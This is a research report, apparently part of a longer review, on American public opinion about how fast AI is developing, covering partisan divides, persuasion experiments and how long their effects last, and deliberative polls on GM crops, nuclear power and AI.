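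Amodei's proposal depends on international coordination, which most Republicans opposed in May, so a Republican could agree with him that AI is moving too fast and still reject his plan. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China, but in Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of them wanted the government to leave AI to the market.

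Some safety measures have so much support that the parties can't be far apart on them. A Quinnipiac University poll found in late September that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans were about a third of the sample, at least 58% of them must have supported the standards, even if everyone who didn't support them was a Republican.

### Companies are acquiring a party

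Voters may also judge AI by whether AI companies seem friendly to their side. In the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap grew to 12 points by 2026. The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In the same research, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

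Anthropic is an exception. Earlier in 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet its scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point, and it ranked 15th of 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. If people simply took their cues from politicians, Republicans would have turned against the company and Democrats would have warmed to it. Perhaps many Republicans never heard about the dispute, or heard about it and agreed with Anthropic.

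Company leaders may not be very persuasive messengers, as the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups showed. People normally find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's commercial interest. But some may suspect that a leading company wants rules to hold back its competitors.

Many people also distrust politicians on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In March, an NBC News poll described by The Washington Times (2026) had found that voters did not trust either party to deal with AI adequately. This distrust may keep AI from becoming polarised for a while, since people who trust neither party have less reason to accept either party's messages. But they can still react against a party they dislike,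 and such reactions seem to have been powerful on climate change.

### What experiments on AI have tested

The most direct way to test whether people follow politicians, experts or company leaders would be to show everyone the same statement about slowing AI and change only the name attached to it. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) ran a related study for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with larger samples in six mostly Republican states.

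Each respondent read about a congressional candidate whose party and position on AI the researchers had chosen at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation did not help with Republican voters, who were roughly neutral on the policy nationally and more hostile to it in the six states. Trump had recently signed an order aimed at state AI laws, but his support had evidently not made the policy popular with his voters.

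The experiment measured how a policy changes people's view of a politician, whereas Lenz was interested in how a politician changes people's view of a policy. People can also easily tell a researcher that they would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone rightly say such answers deserve "a grain of salt".

In one survey, respondents read statements by well-known people with the names removed. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 35% agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that America should clear away red tape to help its companies win. The statements differ in content, so these figures are little evidence of the speakers' influence, but they provide a baseline for a second survey with the names attached. If Republican agreement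 with Sacks then rose while Democratic agreement fell, the changes would measure the effect of the source. Republican voters lack a single cue to follow because Sacks and Hawley, two prominent men in the same party, hold nearly opposite views.

### Polarisation or lasting shared concern?

The main reason to expect polarisation is the direction of recent trends. Since 2021, Democrats have gone from the less concerned party to the more concerned one, and liberals and conservatives have moved apart on extinction risk. Company reputations have become more partisan. The president has a clear position and leads a party whose members have followed him on other issues. On climate change, a gap of a few points between the parties became a very large one in about ten years.

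However, a majority of Republicans said AI was moving too fast in every 2026 poll in the table above, including the one taken after Trump's reply. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety first. Republicans who worry about AI can also find support from politicians in their own party, such as Hawley, while those who worried about climate change had less support by the 2010s. Job losses and data centres also affect people in both parties directly, so people can notice them without politicians pointing them out.

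A moderate, lasting gap between the parties seems the most likely result, closer to the gap on nuclear power than the one on climate change. The share saying AI is moving "too fast" would be perhaps 15 to 25 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and would stay near or above half among Republicans. International agreements and pauses would probably divide the parties more, because they involve China, foreign governments and judgements about the president. Liability and safety testing would divide them less. The outcome depends heavily on what Democratic leaders do. If they make slowing AI central to their attacks on Trump, Republicans who now agree with them will have a reason to reconsider.

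The national figure may not show any of this. Suppose the Democratic share rose to 85%, the Republican share fell to 40% and independents stayed at 65%. If each group made up a third of the public, the total would be 63%, the same as YouGov found in July.

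## Which arguments change minds about AI's pace, and does the change last?

Leaders may influence people through their arguments as well as their party labels. To test an argument without the label, researchers show it to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. In experiments on AI, a short text usually changes the answers of a few people in a hundred. In one large study, researchers questioned people again about two months later and could no longer detect any effect. Few of these experiments measured views on pace, so most of the evidence concerns how dangerous people think AI is or whether they want government to act.

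### Catastrophe or everyday harm

Some campaigners warn about human extinction. Others think this distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this worry in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about a threat to humanity raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not change.

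The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the May experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In June, with a larger sample, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. So people can apparently start worrying about a new AI risk without worrying less about an old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might still divert regulators and funding from present harms, an effect that a survey of individuals can't detect.

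Warnings about everyday harm seem to make people want to act more than warnings about existential risk do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among adults aged 18 to 24.

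A ranking of messages doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, since the top message may only repeat what people already believe and the last may still persuade them. The two studies are therefore compatible. Extinction warnings can make extinction seem more plausible while giving people less reason to sign a petition than a threat to their job does. Campaigners may also be able to combine the two arguments. The story that worked best in Engagious' focus groups started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face incident and then future catastrophe.

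Studies without a control group can make arguments look far more powerful than they are. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a persuasive article may well say it affected them even if their views haven't changed.

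### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a study of 2,440 American adults that came close to testing whether hearing that AI will arrive sooner makes people more likely to want it slowed. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for limiting automation, funding retraining or introducing a universal basic income. Taken together, the three dated texts raised concern about unemployment, but not support for any of these policies.

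UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly increased worry by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable than 2026. A near date might have more effect now that the heads of several AI companies have called for a slowdown. The experiment could also have missed small effects, because with about 600 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

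Information about jobs has had more effect in other experiments, though it has not always made people more worried. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers information about the probability of losing a job to automation, which changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that scientific evidence on automation's likely effects made Americans and Germans less concerned, by an amount that depended on their prior beliefs. Many people expect worse than the evidence suggests, so accurate information can calm them. Neither study measured views on the pace of AI development.

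### The same argument from both sides

The most useful comparison comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Each person read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. The third combined the two. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

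| Outcome | Optimistic | Two-sided | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on AI and automation | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The effects of the two arguments seem to add up. Subtracting the optimistic argument's effect of 2.6 points from the pessimistic argument's 6.7 gives 4.1, almost exactly the effect of the two-sided statement. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than two points, so a match this close is partly luck.

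The pessimistic argument was also much more persuasive relative to the number of people each could still win over. Among people who read nothing, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, equivalent to nearly a fifth of the remaining 36%. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, or about 4% of the original 64%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimistic side, because a reader who wanted government to promote AI could also answer that politicians should intervene.

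The statements moved people towards the middle. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. About two-thirds of Americans already say AI is moving too fast, so further warnings will reach many people who already agree, while arguments for speed have more people left to persuade.

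Wanting politicians to intervene is also different from wanting AI slowed. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. People who had read both sides were more likely to want government action but less willing to sign a petition. Stated willingness overstates how many people act, since about 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition and only about 3% did.

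### Arguments for speed and the race with China

Apart from the growth argument in the optimistic statement, people who favour fast development usually appeal to scientific and medical benefits or to competition with China. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. That support may not extend to faster development, because someone can want AI used to cure diseases and still want companies to take longer to develop more powerful systems.

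A strength of the argument about China is that people can accept it without denying that AI is dangerous. They can argue that if America slows down alone, China will build the dangerous systems anyway, and America will have given up its lead for nothing.

Politico's September 2026 poll suggests how much the risk of falling behind matters. Goddard reports that respondents were split on slowing down at that risk, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Some people hesitated even without the prospect of falling behind. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% of the same poll's respondents thought AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, so at least 15% saw the danger but did not endorse a pause. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue because of AI's potential benefits, compared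 with 58% and 28% of Harris voters.

Americans rate safety well above competition when they don't have to choose. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten thought it highly important for government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A gap of more than 30 points between separate ratings is therefore compatible with an even split when slowing down has a drawback. Some respondents may also have felt that a Chinese lead would be unsafe.

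People seem more willing to accept China taking the lead when the question offers stricter rules rather than slower development. In an April 2026 survey by Change Research, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were less willing. The pollsters and samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would randomly split one sample and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one half.

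Two other findings complicate the race argument. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to think China was ahead in AI as to think the United States was, though many weren't sure. Someone who believes America is already behind may feel more urgency, or may feel there is no lead to protect. People also don't necessarily see competition and cooperation as opposites. In a survey published in 2019 and described in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A plan for both countries to slow down together might therefore avoid much of the trade-off between slowing down and competing with China, at least among people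 who trust China to keep an agreement.

### How quickly persuasion fades

To measure how long an effect lasts, researchers contact the same people again later, without repeating the message, and compare the groups. News in the meantime reaches every group, so any remaining difference should come from the message.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again, about a quarter of the original sample, and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. But if each group shrank equally, the margin of error on the gap between the pessimistic and control groups was about 5 points, so half of the original 6.7-point effect could have lasted undetected.

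Research on other political messages suggests that some effects fade within days and others last for weeks. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised where and when the Texas governor's re-election campaign ran its first television advertisements. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reported that a heavy week of advertising raised the governor's support by roughly 5 percentage points, and that the effect had largely gone a week or two later. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and they could still detect the change a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction by similar amounts, and Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reported the same pattern for many other arguments.

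One likely reason for the difference is that an opinion piece gives people new facts and reasons, whereas an advertisement mostly brings a candidate to mind. If so, the effect of telling people that AI threatens jobs may fade quickly, because most already believe it. An unfamiliar argument, such as why a good record with one AI model is weak evidence about the next, might have a more lasting effect.

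Most experiments test one message at a time, but in public debate somebody usually replies. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing messages in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). When people read opposing messages together, the effects tended to cancel out. When the messages came weeks apart, many people sided with the more recent one, because the effect of the first had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

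### A worked example

Suppose a warning raises by 6 points the share of people who want AI slowed, and a reply lowers it by 2.4 points. The reply is then 40% as strong as the warning, roughly the ratio that Battiston and colleagues found. Suppose also that the two effects are additive and that each has a half-life of two weeks, which is longer than Gerber's advertisements suggest and probably shorter than Coppock's opinion pieces suggest.

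| What people hear | At once | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning, once | +6.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| The warning and the reply together, once | +3.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| The warning at the start, the reply in week 4 | +6.0 | +3.0 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Both together, every two weeks | +3.6 | +5.4 | +6.3 | +7.0 |

In the third row, a much weaker reply reverses the effect only because it comes later. In the last row, the stronger side gains more than it ever did from a single message, even though the other side always replies. Like the earlier calculation for repeated incidents, this row overstates the buildup. In an earlier study, Chong and Druckman found that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Still, the example illustrates how a message that fades within weeks can affect opinion for years if people keep hearing it.

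### Years of argument

One-off experiments are a poor guide to how years of argument will affect attitudes, because they ensure that participants pay attention. Battiston and colleagues, for example, didn't let people continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. Outside an experiment, many people never hear the argument, as happened with the Hugging Face incident.

The experiment measures only the effect of one more message, because the control group has also heard a great deal about AI beforehand. If three years of warnings have already persuaded most of the people who can be persuaded, another warning will have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that warnings don't work.

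These experiments also can't show what happens when people choose their own news and discuss it with friends who mostly agree. Since 2023, liberals have become much more worried that AI might end humanity, while conservatives' views have barely changed. The two sides may have heard different arguments, or heard the same ones from people they trusted to different degrees, whereas everyone in a given group of a randomised experiment reads the same text. To study that, researchers would have to send competing messages to the same panel for a year or more, and let some members choose which to read.

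## What do people conclude after studying and discussing a technology?

Most people polled on AI's pace have never spent an hour hearing both sides. Organisers of deliberative exercises try to find out what people would think if they had. They bring ordinary citizens together, give them balanced material, let them question experts who disagree, and then ask for their views. These exercises have raised support for some technologies and lowered it for others. In the largest one on AI, participants became slightly more positive about the technology, but the organisers asked how chatbots should behave, not how fast companies should develop AI.

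### How the exercises work

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. It usually has six steps:

1. A polling firm surveys a representative sample of the public.
2. The organisers invite some of the respondents to an event. Others form a control group, which only answers the surveys.
3. Participants read a briefing with the arguments for and against each option.
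4. They discuss the options in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. Experts with opposing views answer the questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. Nobody asks them to reach agreement.

News reaches both participants and controls, so if support for an option rises by 10 points among participants and by 4 among controls, the event probably accounts for about 6 of the 10 points. The European Policy Institute explains in notes on one such event that the aim is to reveal what public opinion would be if citizens had the chance to become more informed.

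A citizens' jury is much smaller. About 12 to 24 people hear witnesses for several days, discuss the evidence and write recommendations. A consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s, gives a similar number of people more control. They spend weekends learning about the subject and choosing their questions, then put them to experts at a public meeting and write a report they can all accept.

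A deliberative poll with several hundred participants can estimate how the whole public would answer after the same experience. A jury is too small for that. If 60% of the public would support a policy after hearing the evidence, a randomly chosen jury of 15 would still have a majority against it about one time in five. Juries and consensus conferences are better for learning people's reasons and the conditions they attach to their support, although a report written by agreement may not show how many members had doubts.

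### Modified crops and human enhancement

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. It was much more open than a deliberative poll, because anyone could attend a meeting or send in a form. The Open University reports between 400 and 700 meetings and about 37,000 feedback forms. According to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK, and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances. Another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination.

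People with strong views were more likely to attend the UK GM debate. GMWatch's *UK GM debate tense start* reproduces an observer's notes from the Birmingham meeting, where about 60% of the audience were journalists, scientists, farmers, campaigners, company representatives or others with a professional interest.

The organisers therefore ran ten discussion groups for people who had little knowledge of GM crops or involvement in the dispute. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the debate. The official report concluded that when members of the general population choose to find out more about GM, "they harden their attitudes". This is better evidence than the feedback forms because these people were not activists. But the organisers had no comparable group that skipped the discussions, so some of the hardening may have come from that summer's news.

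In *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006), Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues describe their work as official but independent evaluators of the debate. They also commissioned a survey, for which interviewers visited 1,363 people at home that summer. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that 36% opposed GM food and crops, 13% supported them and 39% were undecided. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says the evaluators thought the debate had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling. The debate was right that more people opposed GM than supported it, by nearly three to one in the survey, but it missed how many were undecided.

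Many respondents also saw both advantages and dangers. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, yet 56% thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

For the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, researchers led from Arizona State University recruited 74 Americans at six sites to discuss using nanotechnology and related methods to enhance human abilities. Hardly any of them had considered the subject before. The forum was a modified consensus conference, with a weekend in person at the beginning and end and online sessions in between. Participants finished less certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks, and they generally wanted treating disease to take priority over improving healthy people. With so few people, the margin of error on any percentage is about 11 points even before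 accounting for who volunteered, so participants' reasons are more informative than the size of the change.

### Nuclear power in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's 2017 deliberation on nuclear power had unusually high stakes. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, and suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion. He then asked a panel of citizens whether to finish them, and said he would follow its recommendation.

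Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation exercises, describes the process. The organising committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It sorted them by sex, age and opinion of the reactors before choosing 500 at random, so that the panel would start with the same balance of opinion as the public. Participants had a month to study a 70-page book in which each side argued its case, and a random half of the copies put the opponents' chapter first. They could also watch 11 video lectures and put questions to experts. In October, 471 of them met for three days of presentations, small-group discussions and questions.

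In the final vote, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). The committee's surveys show how the panel reached this result. The last column excludes undecided people.

| Survey | Finish | Abandon | Undecided | Finish, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57% |
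| Start of the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59% |
| Final vote, no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | Not offered | 59.5% |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points, mostly because undecided people chose a side rather than because opponents became supporters. As a share of people with a view, support rose by only two or three points, since the undecided mostly divided in about the same proportions as everyone else. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) similarly found that about 130 people were undecided before the meeting and only about 13 afterwards. Some individuals changed sides, and the committee's chairman said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views.

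In the same panel, 53.2% wanted to reduce nuclear power in the long run, 35.5% wanted to keep it at its current level and 9.7% wanted more. Finishing the reactors and reducing nuclear power each had majority support, but the overlap could be as small as 13% of the panel. The figures therefore don't establish the claim in The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) that most participants wanted both. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that people who were undecided at first looked for a practical answer, because they wanted to reduce nuclear power but didn't think renewable energy could replace it immediately.

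Japan held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident. The 285 participants considered how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power by 2030. Support for using no nuclear power was 32.6% at the start, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. It rose to 41.1% after participants read the briefing and to 46.7% after the discussions, so more than half of the increase came before they met.

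*Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) compares the two exercises and finds that Japan's participants were far less representative of the population. The questions also differed, since South Koreans had to decide about two partly built reactors while the Japanese were setting a long-term goal. When asked about the long term, South Koreans also moved towards phasing out nuclear power, so the two panels disagreed less than their headline results suggest.

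### Deliberation about AI

The best-documented exercise on AI is a deliberative poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. The participants spent a weekend online discussing 38 proposals on how AI chatbots should deal with users. The table shows the share who thought AI had a positive impact.

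| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |

All four changes are larger than chance would usually produce. But Chang and colleagues give no control group figures for this question, so news or answering twice may have contributed. Participants also used chatbots more over the same period, with the share of Americans who had tried one rising from 59.5% to 71.3%. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, half an hour with ChatGPT made people more positive about AI by a similar amount. The event may therefore have changed opinions partly by getting people to try chatbots.

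Participants became more critical of chatbots in some ways and more favorable in others. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Agreement that chatbots save companies time and resources also rose in every country.

On the 38 proposals, the control groups make it possible to isolate the effect of the event. Participants' average ratings changed significantly more than the controls' on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two in each country, so most of these effects were probably real, but most proposals showed no clear effect at all. Where opinion did move, it often depended on whether users would know what was happening:

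- Germans and Spaniards became more willing to let chatbots respond to a user's emotional cues if the user is informed, by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.
- Brazilians became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without informing the user, by about 1.1 points.

Later work has covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025, Stanford and six companies (Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash) ran a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that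 people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado had discussed a Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the law covers systems that make predictions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots, so the results are unlikely to show much about how participants would judge the race to build more powerful models.

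Smaller panels have discussed AI more broadly. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected Belgians met for three weekends to write recommendations on AI. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 people to follow the events around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Their requests included a global body to govern AI and help for workers adapting to it. Panels like these can propose ideas that a poll would miss, but 11 people can't represent British opinion.

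The University of Maryland uses a cheaper method in which respondents don't discuss the issues. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) had respondents read a briefing, judge strong arguments for and against each policy, and then make a recommendation. Experts on both sides had checked the text. The University of Maryland reports that in a later survey of this kind, 79% favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. The parties differed much more on Annenberg's question about the government's record on regulating AI.

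The Maryland surveys also come closest to the subject of advanced AI. The Fulcrum reports that respondents in an earlier round supported an international agency for large-scale AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But the researchers did not ask respondents for recommendations before briefing them, so the results can't show whether the briefing changed any minds.

None of these exercises measured support for slowing AI development both before and after participants studied AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists projects on chatbots, agents and the quality of information in Taiwan, all about how people should use AI. The best evidence on pace would come from a deliberative poll in which participants discussed a slowdown as one of the options, and both they and a control group were asked about pace.

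### Do informed people become more favourable?

The exercises give little general support to the idea that studying a technology makes people more favourable to it. Studying should have this effect if public doubts come mainly from a lack of understanding, as Bauer says scientists tended to think.

| Exercise | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, GM crops, 2003 | Attitudes hardened in ten small groups | Less favourable |
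| United States, human enhancement, 2008 | Less certain that benefits exceed risks | Less favourable |
| Japan, nuclear power, 2012 | No nuclear power by 2030: 33% to 47% | Less favourable |
| South Korea, two reactors, 2017 | Finish them: 37% to 60% | More favourable, mostly from the undecided |
| South Korea, long-term nuclear policy, 2017 | Support for a phase-out grew | Less favourable |
| United States, AI, 2023 | AI has a positive impact: 50% to 54% | Slightly more favourable |

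People's conclusions seem to depend more on what they were judging than on how much they learned. In the two favourable cases, participants discussed something that already existed, either half-built reactors or chatbots that most of them had tried. In the other four, they were mainly considering what should come next, and became more cautious. Six results are too few to establish a rule, and the British groups had no percentages to compare. But AI's pace is also a question about what should come next, so the small improvement in the Meta exercise may be a poor guide to how deliberation would change attitudes to it.

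Knowledge can also make people like a technology more without making them want fewer rules. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had recently taken a graduate course in AI. The students were more supportive of using AI than the public, but no more supportive of regulating it. Across the study, people who expected more benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but expected benefit did not similarly influence their views on regulation. Students who choose an AI course probably liked AI already, so the comparison can't show what effect the course had. But it does suggest that enthusiasm for AI and demand for rules depend on different things. Annenberg's results for heavy users suggest the same.

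### How far to trust the results

Whoever pays for an exercise usually influences its subject. Meta chose the four countries in the 2023 poll and wanted advice on the behaviour of its products, so participants never had to consider whether companies should build them more slowly. An advisory committee checked the briefing for balance, which protects against one-sided arguments but not against a narrow question. The title of an essay in the online magazine The Dissolve, *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, suggests that critics of the Korean exercise had a similar complaint.

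Briefings are hard to make fair even when both sides help to write them. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors finished, complained that of the 19 claims it challenged in its opponents' chapters, the opponents corrected 2, added notes to 5 and left 12 unchanged. Independent experts had checked the numbers in the book but not the other arguments. The society's side went on to win, so any bias against it can't have decided the result.

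Self-selection is a more serious problem for a forecast. About 30% of the Koreans surveyed were willing to join the panel. For the Meta exercise, YouGov recruited from opt-in panels, and only 9.4% of the people it first interviewed completed the exercise. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already tried a chatbot in 2023, though only a third of American adults were using one in 2024. Matching the panel to the population on age, sex and even initial opinion helps, but people who give up a weekend to discuss AI may still be unusually willing to change their minds.

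Group pressure could also produce some of the changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. This suggests that participants respond to reasons and don't just follow the majority. However, speakers who give good reasons may also seem confident or well informed, and others may be deferring to them because of that.

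Short discussions leave some members little chance to respond. Participedia notes that the Korean groups had nine or ten members and 60 minutes per session, which allows about six minutes each, and that they had to spend part of that time agreeing on questions for the experts.

A randomised trial in and around New Haven, Connecticut, provides firmer evidence that deliberation itself changes opinions. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, calls it the first rigorous evaluation of deliberative polling. Half of the participants discussed the local airport first and half began with a plan for towns to share tax revenue, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet done so. Discussion changed opinions much more on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on the airport, which was already a local controversy. If AI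 follows the same pattern, deliberation will change people's views less the longer the public argues about AI.

There is less evidence on whether the changes last. A deliberative poll on climate change had no later follow-up, according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *Q&A America in One Room*. An earlier event in the series, in 2019, did. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) reported that participants in that event still voted differently from the control group about a year later, and traced this to greater political engagement. So the effects of a weekend of discussion can outlast those of most persuasive messages, but this doesn't establish that people kept the opinions they held when they went home.

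### Does the wider public follow?

South Korea offers a rare chance to compare a panel with the wider public. The organising committee held public debates around the country and television broadcast others, so people outside the panel could hear many of the same arguments. Yet Gallup Korea's polls found that public opinion hardly moved. Support for the reactors was 37% in July and 40% in late September, while opposition was 41% both times (Lim, 2017, *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors*). The polls ended before the panel's three-day meeting, but by then people had been debating the reactors for three months.

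The panel was also a poor guide to later opinion on nuclear power in general. In 2017, 45% of its members wanted to maintain or expand it. The following August, 69.3% of the public did, according to *7 in 10 Koreans approve of nuclear power* (Nam, 2018). The Korean Nuclear Society had helped to commission that poll, so the wording may have favoured nuclear power. But *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (Financial News, 2026) reports that two polls for a government ministry in January 2026 also found 62% and 70% in favour of building new plants. The panel had, however, correctly judged that people who thought carefully about abandoning the two reactors would oppose it.

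The public never had the panel's experience, so this does not mean the method failed. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin once proposed a national "Deliberation Day", when people would discuss the issues in small groups shortly before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls organised face-to-face deliberation "a massive undertaking" and considers whether an automated moderator could make it practical for many more people. Until deliberation reaches something like that scale, most people will form their views of AI from news, conversation and their own experience, and a panel's conclusions will be just one more message they receive.

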